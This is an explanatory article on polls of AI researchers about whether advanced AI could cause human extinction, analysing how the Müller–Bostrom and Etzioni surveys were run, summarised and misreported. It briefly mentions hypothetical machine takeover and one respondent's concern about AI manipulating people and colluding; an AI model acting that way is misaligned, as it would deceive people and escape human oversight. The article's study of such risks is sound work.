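# Surveys of AI researchers as evidence that AI could cause human extinction

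## Why AI researchers were polled about catastrophe

Since 2012, teams at or close to Oxford University have surveyed researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) about when machines will match or surpass people at most work, and how likely this is to end in disaster for humanity. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent out the first questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, led larger surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 under the name Expert Survey on Progress in AI. From 2022, these also asked explicitly about human extinction. People who think the danger is serious have quoted the results widely, mostly to show that AI researchers take it seriously too.

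### The charge of science fiction

Around 2010, most people who knew the idea that AI might end humanity knew it from films. A common dismissal was that nobody who works on AI believes it. Müller and Bostrom (2014) opened the summary of *Future progress in artificial intelligence* by noting that some people felt "intense concern" about the arrival of very capable machines, while others ignored the matter or took it for science fiction. They ran their poll to find out how expert opinion was distributed. Respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.

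People who doubted the danger could also appeal to the experts' authority. When the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed AI researchers about the risks in 2011, a research institute called IIIM presented two of the interviews as good news. *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* begins with the popular picture of humanlike computers controlling everything, then continues, "Fortunately, the experts believe that there are limits to this potential."

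A poll of AI researchers can refute the claim that nobody in the field believes AI could cause human extinction. Sceptics can also use that claim as an argument from authority, saying that nobody else need worry if the people who know the machines best do not. They could no longer argue this if a poll found many worried researchers. Whether the other side could then argue that the danger is likely because researchers think it likely is a separate question.

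### Three claims that one survey might support

Three different claims tend to travel together when people cite these surveys:

- Some practitioners are worried.
- A typical practitioner gives catastrophe a real probability, one too large to ignore.
- The probability that practitioners give is about right.

A few signed statements from well-known researchers are enough to show, without a survey, that some practitioners are worried. By 2017 there were many such statements, and Grace acknowledged in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017) that they had shown worry to be more than a fringe view. But she objected that a list of worried researchers doesn't show how many others are unworried.

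A claim about what the typical AI researcher thinks needs a good survey to support it. The people who answer have to resemble those who don't, they have to understand the question in roughly the same way, and the reported statistic has to describe the middle of the group.

A survey of opinion cannot by itself show that a probability is right. That also requires some reason to think AI researchers are good at forecasting the long-run effects of machines that do not yet exist. Müller and Bostrom (2016) did not claim to have such a reason. In the full version of their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, they remarked that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and said they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded forecasts. Yet they also thought the experts' answers were "reason enough to do research" into what such machines might do. This inference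 does not require the researchers' number to be accurate, only that their opinion be good enough evidence that the risk is not negligible. A critic who thinks their guesses carry no information will still reject it.

### One set of answers, three summaries

Suppose that ten researchers each state the probability that advanced AI will lead to an extremely bad outcome, and that their answers, in order, are:

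0%, 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 80%

The median, the middle value with half the answers on either side, is 2%. The mean, the sum divided by ten, is 12%. One can also count the people who gave an answer at or above some threshold. Three of the ten, or 30%, gave at least 10%.

From the same survey, a journalist could accurately report that the typical researcher puts the risk at 2%, that researchers on average put it at 12%, or that almost a third see at least a 10% chance of disaster. Most readers would think these figures came from different surveys.

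Each summary is sensitive to different answers. The mean depends heavily on the one person who said 80%. If that person had said 30%, the mean would fall from 12% to 7%, but the median and the threshold share would not change. The threshold share depends on people close to the line. If the researcher at 5% had rounded up to 10%, the share would jump from 30% to 40%, while the mean would rise by half a point and the median would not change. This matters because people with no precise probability in mind tend to choose round numbers such as 10%. The median is the natural choice for a claim about the typical practitioner, but it doesn't show how alarmed the most worried minority is.

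If the median answer is 10%, then at least half of the respondents gave 10% or more. "The median researcher said 10%" and "half of researchers said at least 10%" can therefore describe the same finding, though the second sounds much more dramatic.

### Who answers, and what they think the question means

A survey's response rate is the share of invited people who answer. If the ten researchers above were the only ones to reply out of fifty, the response rate would be 20%. If the other forty held the same spread of views as the ten, the results would be the same as if everyone had replied. But if all forty kept silent because they consider the question absurd and would have answered 0%, the true median for the fifty would be 0%, the mean would be 2.4%, and only 6% would give at least a one-in-ten chance. Statisticians call this error non-response bias. It occurs when the people who answer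 hold different views from those who do not. A low response rate leaves more room for this bias but does not prove it, and the replies alone cannot show how large it is.

A framing effect occurs when a change in wording that should not matter changes people's answers. The 2016 survey has a clear example, though it concerns dates rather than danger. Grace's team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey called full automation of labour. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should come no later than the first. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that AI Impacts later extended to cover the 2016 results, gives the median year for an even chance as 2056 at the earliest for tasks and 2106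 at the earliest for occupations. A gap of half a century is hard to explain if respondents already had settled views.

The surveys' term for human-level AI, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), has changed meaning over time. In 2012 Müller and Bostrom applied it to any machine able to do "most human professions" no worse than "a typical human" would. They coined the term because "human-level intelligence" provoked objections and established terms such as "artificial general intelligence" or "singularity" would have tied the questionnaire to particular camps. They later conceded that they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work.

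For the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used a stricter definition of HLMI in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. The 2012 definition required machines to do most professions as well as a typical human, but HLMI now meant that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to disregard tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The change matters for questions about danger as well as dates, because these surveys ask respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and then judge its effects. A machine that outperforms everyone at everything poses different dangers from one that does most jobs passably, so answers could shift between 2012 and 2016 without anyone having changed their mind.

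### Polls before 2012

Donald Michie of Edinburgh University put similar questions to AI researchers, including one about danger, before Müller and Bostrom did. He organised a meeting in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, where ten men, most of them AI researchers, discussed the social implications of machine intelligence. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from archives and found that Michie gave the participants a questionnaire to fill in on the first day and again on the last. It asked when machines would reach adult human intelligence, whether human culture would flourish or atrophy as a result, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over".

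The same questionnaire then went to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Michie published the results in *Nature*, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). About half of those who answered the question about takeover called the risk "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Michie did not say how many answered that question or how he had chosen the 67, and "substantial" could mean almost any probability. Takeover is also not the same as extinction. Still, if the report is even roughly right, the claim that "nobody in the field believes it" was already false forty years before the Oxford poll.

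Michie wrote that forecasting lacked an objective basis and that, for the time being, one could only record samples of subjective opinion, as his survey did. Powell is less comfortable with this approach. She contrasts Michie's preference for quantified prediction with what anthropologists, political scientists or philosophers might have brought to the subject, and sees a parallel in later work that uses surveys to justify a focus on advanced AI and extreme outcomes.

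Nothing comparable followed for more than thirty years. In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project that had given the field its name, and the audience voted on multiple-choice questions with wireless handsets. The organisers did not publish the votes, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed a selection. Asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of 123 voters chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". None of the published questions concerns danger, which would have had little practical relevance for an audience with these expectations. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites a caution from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that many of the voters were probably students. In 2007 the entrepreneur Bruce Klein collected 888 answers online to a single question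 about when AI would surpass human intelligence, but he did not ask about the consequences.

In March 2009 Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel polled 21 people at a Washington conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the project of building machines with broad, humanlike ability. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010), their magazine article about the poll, explained that computers that try to exterminate humanity are a staple of science fiction and that they found the possibility hard to rule out. They therefore asked for the probability of a "negative-to-humanity" outcome if the first machine to pass the Turing test (to converse well enough to pass for human) came from an open-source project, the United States military or a private company. Four of the 21 gave more than 60% in all three cases. Overall the answers "diverged wildly", and some respondents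 feared the machine itself less than the people who would control it. The article concluded that human-level AI in the near future was "not a fringe belief", but this conclusion was about the technology, not its dangers.

Twenty-one people at a meeting of AGI enthusiasts do not represent AI researchers as a whole. AI Impacts points out in its *AGI-09 Survey* that attendees of such a conference probably expect human-level AI unusually soon. The direction of any bias in their answers about harm is less clear. People who believe the technology is near have more reason to think about its dangers, but people who have chosen to build it presumably expect it to do good.

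In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute polled the audience of its own conference in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, received 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks. They also asked respondents to spread their probability over five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". "Existential catastrophe" is Bostrom's term for human extinction or an equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Later surveys repeated versions of this question. The answers were concentrated at both ends of the scale because many individuals gave a lot of weight to both very good and very bad outcomes. Sandberg, posting as Anders3 (2011), wrote in his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* that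 a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular".

Among these efforts, only Kruel's interviews, which began that year and probably ended in 2012, asked explicitly about extinction. He asked 37 experts for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI", by which he meant a self-modifying AGI that nobody had proved safe. That condition should push the estimates up, but most respondents found extinction implausible, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014). Several of the replies quoted there are at or below 1%, and Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." At the other extreme, Michael Dyer thought humans were certain to lose their dominance and would survive only if "our robot masters" chose to keep them around.

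By the end of 2011, there was good evidence that some people in the field were worried, but hardly any evidence of what the typical researcher thought. Of the four polls that had touched on danger, one asked about takeover, another about outcomes negative to humanity, a third about five outcomes ranging from good to bad, and the fourth about extinction if AI were designed carelessly, so nobody could combine their answers or find a trend in them. Müller and Bostrom gave the earlier polls' small samples and particular audiences as a reason to run a new one. They kept the five outcomes almost word for word, and also wrote to the hundred most-cited authors in AI, most of whom, they assumed, had never heard of them.

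## The Oxford poll of 2012 and 2013

### Four groups of experts

Müller and Bostrom approached four groups. In November 2012 they polled the 88 people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI) that Müller had organised in Thessaloniki a year earlier. In December they polled the 111 participants of two Oxford conferences on AGI, about ten days after the event. They had organised one of these conferences and hosted the other. In April 2013 they wrote to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), which has about 250 members and admits only published researchers. The last group, which they labelled TOP100, was the hundred most-cited AI authors in the database Microsoft Academic Search. They selected this group in May, replaced those who had died with living authors, and looked up their addresses on the web.

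The groups differ in outlook as well as size. Müller and Bostrom describe the PT-AI participants as mostly theorists, many of them critical of large claims about easy progress in AI. The AGI participants think the field should return to the goal of general intelligence, and the vast majority do technical work. The most-cited authors also work mostly on technical AI. They are older than the average academic, and many are American.

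The pollsters had only a mailing list for the Greek association. Everyone else received an email with a personal link to a single web page, followed by up to two reminders. In their letter to the most-cited authors, the pollsters warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody took part, and asked people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They also said the results would go into a forthcoming book by Bostrom with the subtitle *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Sceptics could guess the book's general argument from the subtitle, and may have been less inclined to help.

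| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference (PT-AI) | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 2080 |
| General intelligence conferences (AGI) | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek researchers (EETN) | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors (TOP100) | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 2070 |
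| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 2075 |

People who had been to the authors' own conferences were much more likely to answer than people who had probably never heard of them. Someone who belonged to two groups received one email but counted as a response in both, so the 170 responses may have come from slightly fewer than 170 people. Most respondents (107) gave computer science as their home discipline, and 20 gave philosophy.

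The poll goes by several dates. Writers often call it the 2014 poll because Müller and Bostrom published a three-page version in the magazine *AI Matters* that year. Their full chapter came out in June 2016, the year of the next large survey. The paper has also been on a preprint server since August 2025 under that date, so a reader searching for recent surveys may mistake answers from 2012 for current opinion.

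### The four questions

The web page opened with the definition of HLMI, and some respondents had trouble with its references to "most human professions" and "a typical human". One wrote that they could not say what a typical human was. Another, in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, asked whether a program built for a single profession would qualify. If so, this person thought, machines might arguably have reached HLMI already, depending on how one divides the professions.

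Müller and Bostrom first asked respondents to choose, from seventeen options, the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. They wanted people to think about what HLMI would involve before naming a date. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%, while almost 18% selected the statement that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. The strongest systems today are neural networks trained on very large datasets, which combine the options that came fourth and sixth.

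Next, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that HLMI would exist, assuming that scientific activity continued without major disruption. The medians for the whole sample were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Respondents could also tick "never", as 7 did for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. If they also left them out of the medians, 2075 is the median only among people who named a year, and counting each "never" as later than any year would make the median later.

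The combined median of 2040 is also the median for the AGI participants alone. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The abstract reflects this spread by giving the date as "around 2040-2050".

For the third question, participants assumed that HLMI existed and estimated the probability that superintelligence would follow within two years and within thirty years. Superintelligence here meant machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The overall medians were 10% and 75%. Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. This summary fits the AGI participants, whose median for thirty years was 90%, better than the most-cited authors, whose median was 50%.

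In the last question, respondents again had to suppose that HLMI would exist at some point, and judge its overall impact on humanity "in the long run". They divided 100% among five outcomes: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

Respondents were asked to suppose that HLMI would exist, so the probabilities they gave for its effects were conditional on that. A respondent who thought HLMI had a 50% chance of ever existing, and an 18% chance of being "extremely bad" if it did, would put the overall chance of catastrophe from HLMI at 9%. Even those who thought HLMI impossible had to answer as if it would exist. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke complained about this in a comment on the PT-AI site. He found it odd to "force non-believers to assume the future existence of HLMI" and expected this to make the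 answers very difficult to interpret.

Müller and Bostrom also reported the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", though they had asked about the impact of HLMI. The two impacts would be nearly the same if superintelligence followed HLMI quickly and determined the long-run outcome. But half of the most-cited authors who answered gave at most a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, and some of them may have been judging the effects of machines about as capable as a typical worker.

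### Where "about one in three" comes from

These are the mean probabilities, in per cent, that each group gave to the five outcomes:

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference (PT-AI) | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| General intelligence conferences (AGI) | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek researchers (EETN) | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
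| Most-cited authors (TOP100) | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad development at "about one in three". They added the 13% for "on balance bad" to the 18% for "extremely bad" to get 31%. Only the 18% refers to anything like extinction, which readers can easily miss when "one in three" appears next to a sentence about existential risk. The same respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined 52%.

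Nobody asked respondents what they meant by "on balance bad", but several comments on the PT-AI site concern money and work. One anonymous respondent described a possible society in which a few very rich owners of the technology leave the majority with very little. Another thought the biggest social problem would probably be how to distribute the wealth machines produced once they had replaced human labour. These harms are serious, but humanity could survive for a very long time despite them.

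Others wrote about danger more directly, and they disagreed. Stephen Muggleton thought that sales of books and films largely drove the present fear of AI. Wolfram Burgard, a roboticist, had "no fears in this regard". Tom Dietterich, who works on machine learning, thought the main danger was machines that got things done by manipulating people, but he doubted this would happen because several systems with different owners would have to collude. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, expected AI to be harder to control than engineered biological systems and wrote that it was time for the field "to grow up".

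The percentages in the table are means, as Müller and Bostrom noted below it. For timing and for superintelligence, they reported medians as well. A mean of 18% could arise if everybody answered 18%, or if 18 people in every hundred were certain of catastrophe and the other 82 ruled it out. The actual answers surely fell somewhere between these extremes, but the paper gives neither medians nor any measure of spread for this question. Its evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that the typical expert sees an 18% chance of existential catastrophe.

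### How the mix of groups set the headline

The four groups surveyed gave very different probabilities of existential catastrophe. The mean was 18% among participants in the PT-AI conference and 24% among those in the AGI conference, but 6% among the Greek researchers and 8% among the most-cited authors. The combined mean of 18% mostly reflects the views of the conference participants, who supplied 115 of the 170 responses.

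To see how much this matters, one can weight each group's mean by its number of responses. For the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together this gives:

(26 × 6% + 29 × 8%) / 55 ≈ 7%

For the two conference groups:

(43 × 18% + 72 × 24%) / 115 ≈ 22%

And for all four:

(43 × 18% + 72 × 24% + 26 × 6% + 29 × 8%) / 170 = 17%

The last result is one percentage point below the published 18%. The same calculation gives nearly 14% for "on balance bad" instead of 13%, so the two still add up to about 31% and the discrepancy doesn't affect the "one in three" figure.

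The choice of groups affects the result much more, even if every respondent's answers stay the same. If Müller and Bostrom had weighted the four groups by the number of people invited instead of the number who replied, the figure for existential catastrophe would have been about 12%. If they had polled only the most-cited authors, it would have been 8%, and "about one in three" for the two bad outcomes would have become "about one in five". The lower figures for the most-cited authors are awkward because the paper's stated purpose was to find out what "the best experts" thought, and citations are the nearest thing to a test of expertise in any of the four selections.

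Müller and Bostrom printed the whole table and noted the contrast between what they called the "theoretical" and "technical" groups. But they gave it only one sentence and left it out of the abstract and the conclusion.

Their labels are also a little misleading. They classed the AGI participants as "theoretical", although they had written a few pages earlier that the vast majority of this group did technical work. The AGI participants stood out for their interest in general intelligence and their choice to attend conferences about it, so the contrast isn't simply between people who build AI and people who philosophise about it. One of those conferences was on the risks of general intelligence, but only 7 of the 111 had come for that one alone.

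The gap has at least two possible explanations. People who had spent time on the long-run effects of general AI may have known more about the subject, while the technical researchers answered without much thought. Or a conference on general AI may attract people who expect its effects to be dramatic, whether good or bad. The AGI participants put 28% on "extremely good" and only 12% on "more or less neutral", which fits the second explanation fairly well. It also fits the first, because someone who has thought hard about very powerful machines may conclude that a neutral outcome is unlikely. Neither explanation fits the PT-AI participants neatly. Many of them were critical of grand claims for AI, yet they gave existential catastrophe 18% and had the lowest figure of any group for "extremely good".

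The 7% figure is also an imprecise estimate of what technical researchers believed, because it is based on 55 responses. If one of the 29 most-cited authors had answered 100% instead of 0%, that group's mean would have risen by more than three points, so the difference between its 8% and the Greek researchers' 6% is not meaningful. The gap between 7% and 22% is harder to attribute to one or two people, because about eight of the 55 would have had to answer 100% instead of 0% to close it.

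One respondent, Mark Bishop, had raised the problem in his comment. According to the PT-AI site, he had reservations about the sample and suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless it drew on a broad range of engineers who actually work in AI. By "over-optimistic" he probably meant too confident that HLMI is achievable, because he then explained why he could not envisage it. The groups he might have thought too enthusiastic turned out to be more pessimistic about the danger.

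### The people who did not answer

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would be less likely to respond. One person who declined was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, who had argued since the 1970s that AI research rested on mistaken ideas about the mind. He told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. They printed his refusal with his permission and called it characteristic.

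Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the PT-AI participants and 17 from the most-cited authors. They pressed them by personal email to answer, explaining that this would help to measure non-response bias. Three answered, one PT-AI participant and two of the most-cited authors.

Müller and Bostrom then compared these late answers with the earlier ones. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the two late respondents from the most-cited group gave dates 25 years earlier than that group's median. The PT-AI participant gave a date 55 years later than the PT-AI median, but 9 years earlier than the mean, which a few very distant dates had raised. They acknowledged that so small a sample "forbids confident judgment", but said they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later.

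That is true, but it is very weak evidence, because 25 of the 28 people they pressed still did not answer, and those 25 are the most likely to hold Dreyfus's view. The check also left out the Greek association, which accounted for about 224 of the 379 missing responses. Its replies came through a mailing list, so the pollsters could not tell who had answered. They assumed that the group resembled the most-cited authors.

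More importantly for the question of extinction, they reported no comparison of the answers on good and bad outcomes. A sample can be biased on timing without being biased on danger. A researcher who finds talk of superintelligence silly may expect HLMI in 500 years, if ever, and still think it would be dangerous once it existed. Another may ignore the email because the whole subject looks like scaremongering. The check doesn't show which kind of researcher was more common among those who didn't respond.

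Müller and Bostrom cautioned that they had only gauged perceptions and advised readers to take the results "with some grains of salt". In the next paragraph, they nevertheless wrote that "the experts" think superintelligence is likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, which they took as reason enough for research. Even the most-cited authors who replied gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 8%. If their guesses deserve some weight, that is enough to support the case for research despite the objections about the mix of groups surveyed, without relying on the 18% figure.

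Müller and Bostrom also offered a fallback argument that doesn't use the survey results. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop, or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity, so they concluded that someone should investigate. Anyone who accepts this argument has little need of the poll. Dreyfus would have rejected its first premise, because he thought there was a compelling reason to expect AI to fail.

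### The poll in *Superintelligence* and the press

Most people who read about the poll did so in the book that the invitation letter had announced, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), which covers it in a few pages at the end of the first chapter. The book gives the timing medians for all four groups and the combined sample, but it gives the results on superintelligence and on good and bad outcomes only for the most-cited authors and the combined sample. Readers could therefore see that the most-cited authors differed from the rest, but could not tell that the conference participants accounted for the difference.

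He also spelled out HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", wording that the questionnaire had avoided. The definition stayed the same, so this did not affect the numbers, but it helped spread the impression that the experts had given dates for a machine with a human mind.

The guide to the chapter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, written for an online reading group in autumn 2014, notes that the chart of outcomes shows "renormalized median" answers. These are the median answers for each of the five outcomes, scaled to add up to 100%. If the medians added up to 80%, for example, each would grow by a quarter. Using medians reduces the influence of a few very alarmed respondents, but it also makes the chart hard to compare with the paper's table of means. The means are significantly different, according to an endnote to the chart, which gives two of them for "extremely bad": 7.6%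 for the most-cited authors and 17.2% for the combined sample. The combined figure is closer to the recalculated 17% than to the 18% in the paper.

Bostrom thought such polls allowed no strong conclusion because of small samples, selection biases and, above all, the unreliability of subjective opinion. He drew only the "weak conclusion" that a wide range of outcomes may have a significant chance of occurring, including some "as bad as human extinction". He thought the respondents had given too little probability to late dates for HLMI, and he expected superintelligence to follow sooner than they did. He also considered both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes somewhat more likely than they did. The argument for danger in the rest of the book does not depend on their opinions.

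Reviewers mostly repeated the poll's dates for human-level AI. In Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, the reviewer gave no figures for good and bad outcomes, despite the headline. The reviewer wrote that "about 10 percent of AI researchers" believed human-level AI would arrive within ten years, and that half believed it would arrive by the middle of the century. These percentages were the median respondent's probabilities, but the reviewer presented them as shares of researchers. *Book review superintelligence*, a review of *Superintelligence* on the writer Calum Chace's website, similarly gave "50%" as the share of "160 leading AI researchers" who think that AI equal to us in all cognitive functions will exist by 2050, and 90% as the share who think it will exist by 2100.

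In the LessWrong thread *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity*, one reader corrected the Reason review by pointing out that half of the researchers had given a 10% probability by 2022, which is a different claim from the review's. Another found from a graph in the paper that around one expert in ten saw at least an even chance of HLMI by about 2020, so the reviewer had perhaps "got the right number by accident". The two kinds of statement happened to give similar figures for dates, but there is no reason to expect the same for the question about catastrophe.

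Naked Security's *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an 'existential threat'* (2015), published on the security company Sophos's news site in May 2015, misreported the mean probability of 18% as a share of experts. It stated that about 18% of experts "believe that AI will one day pose an 'existential threat' to humanity". The poll contains no such finding. If all 170 respondents had given existential catastrophe a probability of exactly 18%, the mean would still have been 18%, but none of them would have expected it and all of them would have thought it a serious possibility. The headline may therefore overstate how sure the worried experts were and understate how many of them there were.

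The article was careful in other ways. The writer listed all five outcomes, repeated the advice to take the results with some grains of salt, and quoted Dreyfus's complaint without naming him. The writer also tried to allow for non-response, arguing that "one in twenty" would still expect the end of humanity even if everyone who didn't reply would have chosen one of the good outcomes. This works as a calculation of average probability, because if the 379 people who didn't answer had all put 0% on catastrophe, the mean would have been 18% × 170 / 549, or about 5.6%. But it is wrong as a count of people, for the same reason as the headline. Naked Security also described the 550 people invited as the number surveyed, and did not mention the four groups.

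Specialist summaries also obscured the differences between the groups. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes each of the four groups in a paragraph, but the only results it gives are dates. For the most-cited authors, it lists 2022, 2040 and 2075, the medians of the combined sample, instead of the correct 2024, 2050 and 2070. The reading group's guide contains the same mistake, which makes the most-cited authors' date for an even chance of HLMI ten years too early and hides a disagreement in the data.

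The blog Astral Codex Ten was an exception. In a passage that the wiki entry *Nick Bostrom* reproduces, the blog reported that people in philosophy of AI "or other very speculative fields" put the chance of existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in "normal technical AI research" put it at around 7%. It added the caveat that the least speculative people might not have replied. The passage summarizes the result better than the paper's abstract does, though it makes the AGI participants sound less technical than they were.

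*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* ended with a list of suggestions for further projects. One was to poll AI scientists again about dates and the probable effects on society, this time reaching more people and persuading a larger share of them to answer than the Oxford poll had, which the guide considered probably the best survey so far. By the end of 2016 there were two new surveys, one of them by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who wanted to rebut Bostrom's use of the poll.

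## Two surveys in 2016 with opposite headlines

### Etzioni's poll of senior researchers

On 20 September 2016, *MIT Technology Review* published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Etzioni quoted alarming newspaper headlines and traced them largely to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that assessing risks is a job for actuaries with data, and that Bostrom had little data. The main source in Bostrom's book on when human-level AI might arrive was the Oxford poll, which appeared among more than 300 pages of what Etzioni called "philosophical arguments, fables, and metaphors".

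Etzioni complained that Bostrom gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions, and didn't account for how much of the data came from Greece. The first two complaints don't apply to Müller and Bostrom's full paper, which had come out three months earlier and included both. The third is partly true, but correcting for it would make the poll more alarming. Members of the Greek association expected HLMI later than the combined sample did and were the least worried of the four groups about existential catastrophe. Without the Greek group, the weighted mean for that outcome rises from 17% to 19%. The participants in the AGI conferences raised that figure the most, and Etzioni didn't mention them.

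For his own poll, he turned to the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. AAAI elects Fellows for significant contributions, "usually over at least a ten-year period", according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In early March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 Fellows on his behalf. Its only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything from science to social skills, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

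Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. Their answers fell into four categories:

- In the next 10 years: 0%
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5% (6 people)
- In more than 25 years: 67.5% (54 people)
- Never: 25% (20 people)

Etzioni added the last two and concluded that, for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Forty-four of the Fellows chose to give their names, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Etzioni did not report how any of them answered.

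He also printed some of their comments. One Fellow wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Another pointed out that AI researchers were competing with millions of years of evolution, and that single-purpose programs don't cope with a world that isn't neatly divided into separate problems. The third comment was the only one of these related to danger, and it was about Bostrom's character. Its writer called him "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him "the 'Donald Trump' of AI".

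Etzioni conceded that surveys have limited scientific value and are sensitive to phrasing and to the choice of respondents. He defended using one by pointing out that Bostrom had done the same. His closing claim was much more modest than the headline. He counted "the potential risk of superintelligence" among the valid concerns about AI, and said only that the data did not support predictions of superintelligence in the foreseeable future.

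### The reply by Dafoe and Russell

On 2 November the magazine published a reply by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, who had taken part in Etzioni's poll. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected above all that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat to humanity, although the subtitle of his article stated that few of "the people who should really know" believed in one. Russell did believe in such a threat, but he had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him among the experts who supposedly weren't worried.

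The Oxford poll, by contrast, included a question about danger. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave a combined probability of at least 15% to the two bad outcomes, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". This figure is a better guide to the typical respondent than the means in the Oxford paper, because a few very alarmed people could not have produced it. But like the "about one in three" in the Oxford abstract, it does not separate the two outcomes, and it comes from at most 29 respondents.

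They also argued that the two polls did not conflict even on dates. Etzioni's 25 years ended in 2041. In the Oxford poll, the median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2040 for the whole sample and 2050 for the most-cited authors. HLMI was a much less demanding standard than superintelligence, and the median Oxford respondent gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of it. Someone with these views would have ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form. Bostrom presumably would have too, since he thought the Oxford respondents had given too little probability to late dates.

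The rest of the reply disputes Etzioni's step from "more than 25 years away" to "not a threat". Dafoe and Russell compared it to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They quoted Bostrom as saying that his argument does not require a big breakthrough to be near, and pointed out that earlier scientists who had warned about intelligent machines, such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, had not called them imminent either. They also doubted that anyone can know which advances are far off. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

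Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions leave out AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered that nobody faults nuclear engineers who study meltdowns for not mentioning cheap electricity. Bostrom had in any case written about the benefits in extravagant terms.

In a response printed below theirs, Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Donald Trump. He said all three agreed that scientists should assess the risk with data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that his article had "offered unique data on this topic", and left their remaining differences to be resolved over time. He did not address the objection that his question was about dates.

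### What a question about dates can measure

That objection is correct. The probability that superintelligence causes a catastrophe is the product of two others:

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence arrives) × P(catastrophe if it arrives)

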